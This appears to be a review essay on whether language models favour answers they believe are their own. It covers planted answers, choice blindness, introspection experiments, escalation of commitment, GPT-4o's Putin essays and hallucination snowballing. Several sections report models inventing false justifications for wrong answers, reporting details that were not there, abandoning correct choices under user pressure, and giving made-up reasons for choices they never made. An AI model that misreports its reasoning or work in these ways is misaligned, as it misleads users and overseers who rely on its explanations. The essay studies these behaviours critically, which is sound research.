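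The experiment also tested the effect of a label more than that of actual authorship. According to Kumaran and colleagues, the answer credited to LLM 1 was the "original answer" with a new label. A single letter has no style that a model could recognise, so the model could probably tell whose answer it was only from the prompt.

### Statements of authorship and position in the conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that models judge work more favourably when it appears in their own earlier turn, but that explicitly stating who wrote it has little effect. This seems to conflict with the Gemma result, where such a statement removed the whole bias.

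Both findings can hold if models treat text in their own turn as theirs unless told otherwise. Khullar and colleagues tested explicit statements only on text in a user's turn. Kumaran and colleagues' published prompts suggest that their visible answer stayed in the model's turn, and that the user's next message then told the model the answer was not its own. Such a statement might work on text in the model's turn even if no statement can make a model treat a user's text as its own. The warning about unknown accuracy may also have contributed to the result, and the studies measured different outcomes, keeping a letter in one and rating a piece of work in the other. An experiment that varied the turn and the statement separately, on a single task, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

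Explicit statements about identity can have very large effects in other tasks. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to pair the names of AI systems with pleasant and unpleasant words. When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, its pairings favoured GPT over Gemini 94% of the time. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, they favoured GPT only 0.2% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for its own name over GPT fell from 99% to 56% when it was given a false identity. These results make it harder to argue that models ignore what they are told about themselves. But the prompts were standing instructions about who the model was, and the task involved no earlier answer, so the results don't show that a model will defend an answer because someone says it wrote it.

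### Choice blindness in people

People can also be wrong about which answers are theirs. In the first experiment on what psychologists call choice blindness, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, received the photograph, and explained their choice. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time, and 70% were still unnoticed after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

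The effect extends to moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a paper slip lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back, exposing statements with the opposite meaning underneath. The ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it strongly.

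The experimenters then had each person read out three answers, two of them reversed, and explain them. People caught just under half of the reversals, including those they mentioned only afterwards, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read the transcripts to check what participants had argued for. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

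People missed 31% of the reversals even when they had given the most extreme answers, 1 or 9 on the nine-point scale. The average undetected reversal moved a person's position by 4.4 points. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

Some participants may have noticed the change and kept quiet because an experimenter had just read their supposed view back to them. To make correction easy, Hall and colleagues promised not to argue or judge, and they gave participants several chances to report a suspicion during the debriefing. Participants could also say they had misread the question. Politeness probably explains some of the silence, but it does not explain well why people went on to argue for those views.

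So people can defend an answer they didn't give, provided they believe they gave it. This belief can also change their preferences. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in such studies show, within seconds of the swap, a greater preference for the option they originally rejected.

### Telling models that they chose the other response

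In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a version of this experiment on people and models. The task was to choose the better of two AI-written replies, the kind of judgment developers collect to train chat systems.

Fifty people took part online, each making 20 choices. After four of these choices, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked for their reasons. They reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Their written reasons suggest that fewer people were fooled than this low rate implies. Only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly described the swapped-in reply, while 69 described the reply the person had chosen and 71 were too vague to classify. Many people seem to have kept their real choice at least partly in mind without objecting to the false one.

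Wu then tested fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose between two replies and explained its choice, and this answer stayed in the context window. The user's next message took one of three forms:

- a calm false statement ("Great, so you preferred Response A", when the model had chosen B) and a request to elaborate
- a true statement of the model's choice, with pressure to reconsider because the user thought the other reply was much better
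- the true statement with no pressure, as a control

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement about their choice in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in between 4.1% and 33.0%. Pressure from the user had a much larger effect. Among the thirteen models that received the correct version of the pressure condition, the median model gave up its choice in 91.4% of trials. Most models could therefore report their choice accurately and still abandon it as soon as the user disagreed, so a model's rejection of a false statement about its choice is evidently not a sign that it will keep that choice.

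When Wu had the models first state only a letter, with no reasons, acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the fifteen. The largest rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance fell in one model, and six rejected nearly all the false statements with or without their earlier reasons. Wu's abstract says that removing the earlier reasoning makes blindness "surge" to over 50%, which describes the extreme case, DeepSeek-R1, rather than the typical model.

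Wu infers that some models detect the falsehood by shallow matching against their earlier text. A claim that the model preferred A clashes more obviously with a paragraph praising B than with the letter B alone. But the letter was still in the context window, so DeepSeek-R1 could have objected. It may have failed to check, or checked and gone along with the user. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because even a calm false statement shows the model which reply the user expects it to defend.

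Wu also reports that models accepted more false statements when their first preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak when it differed from the choice recorded in the original human data, which is a poor measure of how strongly the model preferred one reply to the other.

In the human experiments, the false record replaced the true one, whereas Wu's models were given a false claim with the true record directly above it. Replacing the answer in the model's own turn with the wrong one would match the human experiments more closely.

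### Words inserted into the model's own turn

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic describes such an experiment. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then forced a random word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say the word or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

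A word therefore doesn't count as intended just because it appears in the model's turn. To tell whether it intended a word, a model could reread the sentence and work out what it would have said, or it could draw on its internal activity from just before the word appeared, which includes a prediction of what would come next.

To test whether the second route plays a part, Lindsey changed that earlier activity. Lindsey first recorded the model's activity when it was asked to talk about bread, then subtracted the average for other words, leaving a pattern that roughly represents bread. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity at points before the forced word. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed more often that it had meant to say the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of it. In the bread example, it then backed away from its explanation, which was too strange to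 maintain.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching pattern reduced the share of replies that called the word an accident. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Adding the pattern later, while the model read the question about its intentions, had no similar effect. This timing matters because a pattern for bread might simply make the model say yes to any question about bread.

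The model calculates the earlier activity from the text in its context window, so the activity is more like a forecast than a memory of having written something. The model tends to treat a word as intended if it matches the forecast and as unintended if it doesn't. When a language model treats an answer as its own, this may therefore mean roughly that it would have given that answer.

A model's own answer will usually match its forecast, but an answer planted by an experimenter often won't. When Gemma 3 12B abandoned three quarters of the planted wrong answers about even numbers, it may have been rejecting them as not its own as well as correcting them. Experiments with planted answers could therefore understate how strongly a model sticks to its own answers. A planted random word is an extreme mismatch, though, and a model would presumably be less likely to reject a plausible verdict on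 a close case as not its own.

The ability is also unreliable. In a separate test, Lindsey added a concept to Claude Opus 4.1's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. It detected and correctly named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the best settings.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues planted whole answers to questions on which a model had shown a stable preference. When asked, the newer Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the planted answers that opposed its preferences, and it never disowned an answer it had actually written. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning that anything was wrong, so a model, like Wu's human participants, can fail to report a swap without being fooled by it. An odd writing style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a clash with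 their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual view.

### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. In the classic human experiment, people escalated most when they had made the first investment themselves and it had gone badly. This design is suited to testing whether ownership matters because it compares decisions people made themselves with decisions they inherited.

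In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted it for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. In the high-responsibility version, the model played a financial executive and gave $10 million to one of two company divisions. The model was then told that senior management was watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. After a fictional five years, the model was reminded of its decision, told how the division had done, and asked to split another $20 million. In the low-responsibility version, the model played a new executive whose predecessor had made the first investment.

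The other three studies changed the model's role. In one, it advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. In another, two models exchanged three rounds of messages, as equals or with one in charge. In the last, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. His stock options depended on that division, he was going through a divorce, and he had a child's college fees to pay.

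| Situation | Source of the earlier commitment | Result when the division had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Investor, high responsibility | The model's own decision | Gave it $4.65 million of $20 million |
| Investor, low responsibility | A predecessor | Gave it $5.18 million of $20 million |
| Adviser | The vice president | Backed reinvestment in 0 of 500 cases |
| Two models, one in charge | High-responsibility version | Escalated in 46.2% of cases |
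| Two models as equals | High-responsibility version | Escalated in 99.2% of cases |
| Long-serving executive | A history written into the prompt | Gave it 69% of $50 million on average |

The first two rows are the only direct comparison between the model's own decision and someone else's, and the result reverses the human pattern. The model gave a failing division slightly less of the money when the original mistake was its own (23%) than when it was a predecessor's (26%). After good results, it gave the division about $14 million in both versions. The threat to its job appeared only in the high-responsibility version, so the extra caution may have come from the threat rather than from having made the decision.

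This need not conflict with the choice-supportive bias in the two-turn experiment. In that experiment, models kept a visible answer when nothing contradicted it, but often gave it up when something did. Five years of poor results strongly contradict an investment decision.

As an adviser, the model never supported putting more money into a division that had done badly. Barkett and colleagues report that it "supported escalation" in 26% of cases overall, but that average includes its support for plans to move the money elsewhere.

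The published figures behind the 99.2% escalation rate for two equals are inconsistent. The table gives the average share of money that went to the consumer division as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, which are exactly the two escalation rates. It then gives the overall average as 0.487, but two groups of almost equal size should average about 0.73. The paper's discussion also lists this study among those in which the model behaved rationally. A rate of 99.2% would be alarming, since people often use a second model to check the first, but it is hard to say how often the paired models escalated until someone reruns the experiment.

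o4-mini escalated most clearly when it played a long-serving executive, giving the failing division at least 60% of the money in 97% of 2,000 trials. But the prompt supplied the whole history, so o4-mini had made no earlier decision of its own in this study. The prompt also gave the executive a financial stake in the failing division, so investing there partly served his own interests. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split rather than with the choices of an executive who had the same stock options and family troubles but had never championed the division.

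## Attitude change after a model writes a one-sided essay

An experimenter can also have the model argue for one side itself, instead of writing a past commitment into the prompt. Psychologists have long used this method, called induced compliance, with people. Lehr and colleagues ran a version of it on GPT-4o in late 2024. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him, and its ratings moved a long way towards the side it had argued. They moved further when the prompt had offered it a choice of side. The case for a humanlike process depends mostly on this effect of choice, so it matters how large the effect is and whether people show it at all.

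### Induced compliance in people

In the earliest induced-compliance experiments, psychologists varied how much they paid people to argue against their own views. Dissonance theory predicts that people paid very little will change their attitudes more than people paid a lot, because a small payment gives them less justification for doing so. Later experimenters mostly varied choice. Typically, a student writes arguments for raising tuition fees. Under high choice, the experimenter reminds the student that taking part is voluntary, and under low choice the experimenter simply tells the student to write.

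Choice matters in the theory because a student who was told to write the essay can attribute it to the instruction and go on opposing higher fees. A student who agreed freely has no such explanation, and can resolve the conflict between essay and opinion by changing the opinion. Self-perception theory, a rival account, can make the same prediction without assuming any discomfort. It holds that people work out what they think partly from what they do, and that a voluntary essay is better evidence of their opinions than a compulsory one.

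Two reviews of the published experiments found average effects of 0.81 and 0.51 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) within the groups. Those are respectable effects, but many of the experiments had only about 20 people per group. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated one of these experiments on a much larger scale in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. The 1983 original had ten people in each group and an effect of 2.40, far above what social psychologists usually find.

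The replication involved 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Of these students, 1,891 wrote in favour of an unpopular university policy under high choice, 1,725 did so under low choice, and 1,282 wrote a neutral essay under high choice. In 37 of the laboratories, the policy was a rise in tuition fees. All but two laboratories measured the students' attitudes at least a week beforehand, which many earlier studies had not done.

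Choice had no significant effect on attitudes, but students who had argued for the policy reported significantly different attitudes from those who had written about something neutral. With groups this large, the study would very probably have detected a choice effect even a third the size of the smaller published average.

This does not refute dissonance theory. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students under low choice still wrote something they disagreed with, so they may have felt some dissonance too. The essay may also have changed attitudes because students who spent time thinking of arguments for higher fees found some of them convincing. But the replication changes what a humanlike result would look like. The best available evidence is that writing an essay shifts people's attitudes about as much whether or not they chose to write it. Lehr and colleagues treat the effect of choice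 as well established in people, and the main text of their January 2025 preprint does not mention the replication.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

The first of the two GPT-4o studies consisted of 150 conversations in the ChatGPT web interface, 50 in each of three groups. The opening message said that the researchers needed essays for a future experiment. It included the sentence "You can freely choose which type of essay to write", and added that they already had a few essays against Putin and needed more in his favour, or the reverse. In the third group, the model wrote essays about the normal distribution.

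The researchers next told GPT-4o that it would do an unrelated task and asked it to rate Putin from its broad knowledge of the world, adding "Please do not base your answers on the prior task". The model rated Putin's overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision, each on a seven-point scale. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating could not influence another. They had noticed that GPT-4o's ratings drifted between days and accounts, so they always ran one conversation of each kind together, on the same account and day.

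Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings into one score, scaled so that zero was the study's average and one unit was the standard deviation of all the scores. GPT-4o averaged 1.04 after writing an essay supporting Putin, 0.00 after one about the normal distribution and −1.03 after one opposing him. The difference between the two Putin groups was a Cohen's d of 3.78. On the seven-point scales, it was about 1.5 points for overall leadership and 2 for Putin's effect on Russia, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025).

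The instruction to ignore the essay did not cancel its influence. This is less surprising for a language model than for a person, because the essay was still in the context window and the instruction only added another sentence to that context. "Attitude change" also overstates the result, because the researchers had turned off ChatGPT's memory and the next conversation started with no trace of the essay.

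Lehr and colleagues accepted that a plain context effect could explain the results of their first study. But they reasoned that such an effect would be "agnostic to the introduction of choice or agency", so they designed the second study to test whether choice made a difference.

### How much depends on choice

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Half used the same opening messages as before. In the other half, the opening message told GPT-4o that it must write an essay in favor of Putin (or against him, or about the normal distribution) and ended with a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." Everything after the essay was the same.

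| Essay | Average rating, no choice | Average rating, choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 | +0.395 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 | +0.105 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 | −0.168 |
| Gap between the two Putin essays | 1.759 | 2.322 | +0.563 |

When GPT-4o was told which side to argue, its attitudes toward Putin after writing a positive essay and after writing a negative one differed by 1.76 units. When it had a nominal choice of side, they differed by 2.32 units. Most of the effect therefore appeared without a choice, and offering one increased it by about a third.

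Measured from the relevant normal-distribution group, choice adds 0.29 to the shift after a favourable essay and 0.27 to the shift after a hostile one, both statistically significant. Without that baseline, choice seems to matter much more for favourable essays. Lehr and colleagues attribute this difference to a small general rise in ratings under choice, which adds to the effect for favourable essays and hides part of it for hostile ones. The similar increases in the table support their explanation.

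The preprint describes the effects as enormous by human standards, with a d of 3.23 between the two Putin groups without choice and 4.18 with it. This comparison is misleading because Cohen's d divides the difference between groups by the spread within them, and 150 conversations with one model, all starting from the same message, naturally vary less than 150 people do. In one pilot study, choice widened the gap from 2.4 to 2.9 points on the seven-point scale, an increase of about a fifth, but d more than tripled, from 5.9 to 18.8, because GPT-4o gave nearly the same rating every time within each group.

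Human studies also usually compare high choice with low choice for the same essay. For GPT-4o, this comparison gives 0.98 for essays supporting Putin and 0.25 for essays opposing him, one above and one below the published human averages. Given the replication, GPT-4o's response to choice resembles the older literature more closely than it resembles the behavior of actual students. Lehr and colleagues call GPT-4o's large shift without choice atypical of people, but that shift looks more like what the replication found than the effect of choice does.

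### The check on essay quality

GPT-4o might write better essays when it has a choice, and then respond to the better arguments. To test this, Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays on four questions: how good a leader the writer seemed to think Putin was, how positive the essay was, how clear it was, and how satisfying a reader who already agreed would find it. They had planned to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude consistently refused to rate pro-Putin essays as persuasive.

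Claude rated the essays for Putin slightly more positive under choice (6.41 versus 6.28 out of 7), and also the essays against him (1.14 versus 1.04). The second difference counts against this explanation, since milder attacks should have led to milder ratings. Adjusting for all four of Claude's scores reduced the extra gap due to choice only from 0.563 to 0.528.

Some of these ratings were so close to the maximum that they left little room for differences between groups. Average clarity, for example, was at least 6.87 out of 7 in every group. The question about satisfying a like-minded reader left more room, with averages between 5.7 and 6.3, and choice did not significantly affect those ratings either. Better essays are therefore an unlikely explanation.

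### Different topics and different wordings

The choice and no-choice messages differ in more than whether they offer a choice. The no-choice message contains "must" and "I insist", while the choice message mentions a stock of essays on the opposite side and ends by asking for a case that Putin is "either a good or a bad leader". Because each condition used only one wording, the sample of 900 gives a precise estimate of the difference between these two messages but cannot show whether other ways of giving or withholding a choice would have the same effect.

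The pilot studies help with this, because Lehr and colleagues used them to try other wordings, questions and leaders before settling on the final design. The table gives the gap between the favourable and hostile groups, in points on the seven-point scale, for the first nine pilots. In the last five, after GPT-4o wrote the essay, the researchers also had it acknowledge that it had, or had not, chosen freely.

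| Leader and question | Conversations | Acknowledgement step | Gap, no choice | Gap, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, overall leadership | 300 | No | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| Putin, vision | 300 | No | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Putin, leadership style | 300 | No | 3.14 | 3.26 |
| Xi Jinping, overall leadership | 120 | No | 2.18 | 2.35 |
| Xi Jinping, overall leadership | 120 | Yes | 1.03 | 1.95 |
| Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, overall leadership | 80 | Yes | 2.00 | 2.67 |
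| Putin, effect on Russia | 86 | Yes | 2.40 | 2.90 |
| Putin, leadership style | 80 | Yes | 2.90 | 3.03 |
| Putin, economic policies | 80 | Yes | 1.03 | 1.67 |

The gap was wider with choice in all nine pilots, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size varied widely, however, and on leadership style it was close to zero with or without the extra step. In the median pilot, the gap without choice was 78% as large as the gap with choice, close to the proportion in the main study.

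The two pilots on Xi differ mainly in the acknowledgement step. This step made the effect of choice much clearer by shrinking the gap without choice from 2.18 points to 1.03. The gap with choice also shrank, from 2.35 to 1.95. These figures are rough, with 20 conversations per group, but they suggest that having the model state that it was under orders weakens the essay's influence, while having it state that it chose freely does not strengthen it. If the model needed to justify a free choice, we would more naturally expect stating that choice to strengthen the essay's influence.

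The sentence telling GPT-4o to ignore the essay was also added late. Lehr and colleagues suspected that the model's ratings were partly sycophantic, since it also rates Putin more highly after a user calls him underrated. They expected more sycophancy when the user had insisted on a favourable essay, which would hide some of the effect of choice. Ordinary sycophancy is therefore a poor explanation for that effect. In a pilot of 80 conversations without the added sentence, the differences between the choice and no-choice groups were not significant, and choice widened the gap by about 15%, compared with 32% in the main study.

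The Harvard Gazette article says that replications with essays on Xi and El-Sisi confirmed the results. If these replications are the pilots in the preprint's supplement, that claim is fair for the effect of writing an essay but too strong for the effect of choice. The first Xi pilot found no significant effect of choice, and the later ones added the acknowledgement step. With El-Sisi, choice significantly increased the shift only after favourable essays.

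Tests on other models are harder to compare with the results of Lehr and colleagues. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) gave several proprietary and open models psychological tests, including one for cognitive dissonance, and reported that the models contradicted themselves. If a model contradicts itself without resolving the contradiction, it has not shown the attitude change that Lehr and colleagues reported.

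### The critique and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, dispute the reasoning behind the second study. Lehr and colleagues treat the context effect as a rival hypothesis and count the effect of choice as evidence against it. But everything that shapes a model's reply in a conversation does so through its context window, and the words "freely choose" and "I insist" are in that window along with the essay. A context effect can therefore depend on choice. An analogue of selfhood is only one possible explanation of why these words have this particular effect.

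Explaining the effect of choice by attributing a self to the model also assumes a lot, even though models respond strongly to many changes that should not matter. Cummins and colleagues cite work showing that arbitrary differences in a prompt's formatting or wording can alter a model's output dramatically, and nobody explains those differences that way. To show that choice is special, Lehr and colleagues would have to compare its effect with the effects of other rewordings, which their studies do not do. If making the prompt more polite or moving a sentence also widened the gap by a third, the result would be little evidence of agency. Preregistration protects the main result against chance, but it does not solve this problem, since the researchers had already adjusted their messages over a series of pilots.

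Prediction alone could produce the effect. Someone who volunteers to praise Putin probably thinks better of him than someone whose employer insisted on it. Human writing presumably reflects this, so a model trained to continue it should predict a warmer opinion after voluntary praise than after compulsory praise. This explanation would also fit the Xi pilots, in which the essay had less influence when the model was made to acknowledge that it was under orders. Language surely reflects the link between what people freely say and what they believe, even if, as Steven Lehr told the Harvard Gazette, dissonance is not known to be embedded in language the way group-based biases are. The explanation is close to self-perception theory, except that the model need not be drawing conclusions about itself. It could be inferring an author's opinion from the text, as any reader does.

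In the second part of the critique, Cummins and colleagues repeated the first GPT-4o study three times, with the model writing the essay in some conversations and the user's message supplying it in others. They ran one version in the chat interface and another through the API. In the third, they put the whole exchange in a single block of text, with labels attributing the essay to the model or the user. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in every condition of all three versions, including those where the user had provided all the text.

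This is strong evidence that GPT-4o's attitude can shift towards an essay it didn't write. It also weakens the first study's dissonance explanation, because nobody needs to justify an essay that someone else wrote. But the commentary doesn't rule out that authorship makes a difference, because it plots its results without reporting a test of whether the shifts were equally large. Its broader claim that a model cannot meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's is too strong, given the other evidence that models treat text in their own turn differently. Similar shifts can also have different causes. A user who pastes in 600 words of praise for Putin appears to admire him, so some of the shift after a supplied essay may be sycophancy.

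More importantly, Cummins and colleagues did not vary whether the model was offered a choice of which essay to write. Their experiments address only the three quarters of the effect that Lehr and colleagues had already conceded might be a context effect. They dispute the remaining quarter with their argument about prompt wording but have no data against it.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they had treated the model as a person. They correctly note that they had described GPT-4o as mimicking dissonance and had denied that the results indicated sentience. The original preprint compares the model to something that walks and quacks like a duck without necessarily being one. But it also argues that if an agent's choice changes the effect, then an agent must exist, "at least as a point of cognitive reference". Cummins and colleagues criticize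 that inference, and a denial of sentience does not answer their criticism.

The reply also offers new data that, according to its summary, invalidate the critique's claim about the evidence. The summary gives neither the design nor the results. Data on authorship alone would answer only part of the critique, because a larger shift after self-written essays would not explain why choice matters.

The most useful experiment would vary both choice and authorship. In some conversations, the model would write the essay, either freely or under orders. Others would contain a named stranger's essay, with a note saying whether the stranger had volunteered or been ordered to write it. If choice widened the gap only for the model's own essays, ownership would have to be part of the explanation. If choice widened the gap equally for both authors, GPT-4o would be responding to what a free choice reveals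 about any author. Repeating each condition in a dozen different wordings would also address the objection about prompts.

### Building the theories into simulated people

Another approach is to write a theory of attitude change into a program and test whether the program behaves like the people in the old experiments. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues did this in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), using Gemma 2, a family of open-weight Google models. Each simulated participant had an invented personality and a set of memories, and Gemma 2 generated what the participant did next. A second component, the game master, ran the experiment and determined the results of the participants' actions.

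The program implements each theory as a series of questions that it asks the model before the participant acts. In the dissonance version, the model summarises the situation, lists three of the participant's attitudes and three beliefs, and checks whether any of these conflict with each other or with the participant's behaviour. If it finds a serious conflict, the program records that the participant feels discomfort. The model then proposes three ways to remove the conflict, by changing an attitude, a belief or a future action, and picks the most plausible. The program stores the chosen change as a thought in the participant's memory, where it can affect later answers.

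A second version follows self-consistency theory, which holds that only conflicts with a person's view of themselves as moral or competent cause dissonance. A third follows self-perception theory, so it skips the search for conflict and has the participant reflect on their own behaviour through three questions. A fourth uses no theory, and Gemma 2 just continues the story.

Matyas and colleagues tested all four versions in three classic experiments. One was the boring-task experiment, in which a participant spends half an hour turning pegs and then, for a small payment, tells the next person that it was enjoyable. The other two involved making a difficult choice between items and expecting to do something unpleasant. The three versions with a theory reproduced the human attitude changes in every experiment, while the version without one showed no attitude change in any condition.

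The successes are weak evidence for the theories. The dissonance version nearly tells the model to find a conflict and consider changing an attitude, so some attitude change is to be expected. Matyas and colleagues also had to adjust the simulations by hand until the expected effects appeared reliably. In early runs, every participant waited in the same café before the experiment, which caused unintended dissonance in characters who disliked such places. The researchers acknowledge these adjustments and consider them part of the method, since they reveal conditions that the original theories left unstated. Simulations based on three different theories all produced the human pattern, so a match with human behaviour in the GPT-4o studies cannot show which process produced it.

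The version without a theory is more informative. If language models had absorbed a general drive for consistency from human writing, the boring task should have brought it out, since it is the textbook case of dissonance. Yet Gemma 2 showed no such effect without being given the theory, while GPT-4o's ratings shifted a great deal without one. This may be because the models differ, or because Gemma 2 was playing invented characters. But the amount of one-sided text seems at least as likely a reason. A simulated participant's record describes how tedious the peg task was as well as the lie about it, whereas GPT-4o rated Putin just after writing about 600 words arguing one side.

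## Reasons produced to fit an answer already given or formed

A single word can shape what a model writes next, much as GPT-4o's essays shaped its ratings of Putin. A model that has written "No" then has to explain why the answer is no, and if that answer is wrong, the explanation will probably contain something false. The influence may start before the model writes an answer. If its internal activity already favours one before it writes its chain of thought, that chain of thought is called post-hoc reasoning.

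### False claims in support of wrong answers

Early evidence comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), who in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The models had to say whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. The right answer was always yes for the primes and always no for the senators and flights. A model that answered wrongly therefore had to support its answer with a specific false claim about a factor, a senator or a flight.

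For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) When asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

On average across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT answered 60% wrong and GPT-4 answered 83% wrong, and both justified every wrong answer. When asked separately about the false claims in their justifications, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%. ChatGPT's rejection rate ranged from 37% for the primes to 97% for the flights. Zhang and colleagues use the term "hallucination snowballing" for justifying a wrong answer with false claims that the model can reject separately. "Hallucination" is the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

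Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, too little to check a large number for factors, so its first word is often not much better than a guess. That word stays in the context window, and the most likely continuation is an explanation of it. Since a wrong answer has no true explanation, the model has to retract the answer or invent an explanation. GPT-4 retracted its answer in a few cases.

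The correct reply to the check was "no", so a model could appear to recognise its mistakes by saying no to everything. On the primes, such a model would also get the original question wrong. Always saying no can't explain the results for senators and flights, where the wrong answer was yes. But the paper doesn't report how often the models rejected true claims overall, so some of the 67% and 87% recognition rates may reflect a general tendency to say no to narrow questions.

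Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, so that the models reasoned before answering, cut the error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Out of 1,500 questions, the number on which GPT-4 gave a wrong answer and supported it with a claim it could separately reject fell from 1,086 to 55. These were nearly all of its 58 remaining errors, so a mistaken step in the reasoning can apparently commit a model in much the same way as a mistaken answer.

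*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a similar pattern in longer factual answers from open-weight models. In the Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim made the next claim 8% more likely to be unsupported in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 71% more likely in a model with 8 billion. The larger model still made far fewer errors. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. The paper's opening statement that bigger models are less reliable therefore applies to how strongly their errors cluster, not to how many they make.

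Errors could also cluster because neighbouring claims concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti partly addressed this by using a stronger model to adjust word probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next one. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, which suggests that the first error contributes to the second, although the stronger model's help might have prevented many of them even if the first error had no effect.

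Much newer and larger models also invent support for early mistakes. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) had models attempt visual puzzles by clicking and dragging on a screen, and examined the reasoning in 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B. In 74% of them, the model made the screen seem to fit its mistaken belief by reporting a detail that was not there. In 58 attempts the reasoning reached the correct solution, but in 36 of these the model went back to its first, wrong belief. Invented details appeared in 86% of those 36 attempts, compared with 55% of the 31 attempts in which the model never questioned its belief.

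This sample leaves out every attempt in which a model noticed its mistake and then solved the puzzle, so it can't show how often models correct themselves. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models and found that correcting a false premise was fairly uncommon, but more common in larger models.

### Explanations of a choice that never took place

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether a model can make a choice without writing it down. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov inserted that reply and later asked which option the model had chosen. The answers included all ten options.

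The model cannot have chosen an option by the time of the "DONE". The context window held the same text in every run, so the model's internal state was also the same, and any choice it contained would have been the same in every run. The model may have leaned towards some options, but a particular option was selected only when the software sampled an answer to the later question.

Once an option was in the text, the models stuck to it. When the system prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When Shkolnikov instead left a model's sampled choice in the conversation, the model's later preference matched it about 99% of the time.

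When asked to explain its choice, a model also gave a reason for whichever option the conversation now showed as its choice. That reason can't have determined the choice, because a random draw determined it. The models could report a real reason if it was in the prompt. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it (that the option was even-numbered), they gave that reason.

The test did not let the model reason privately before replying. A model that could write a chain of thought first might record an option there, and that choice would then exist for as long as the software kept the text.

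Questions with a definite answer also differ from arbitrary choices. A question about whether an action is acceptable describes the action, and the answer depends on that action, so the model's state can favour one answer before the model writes anything.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

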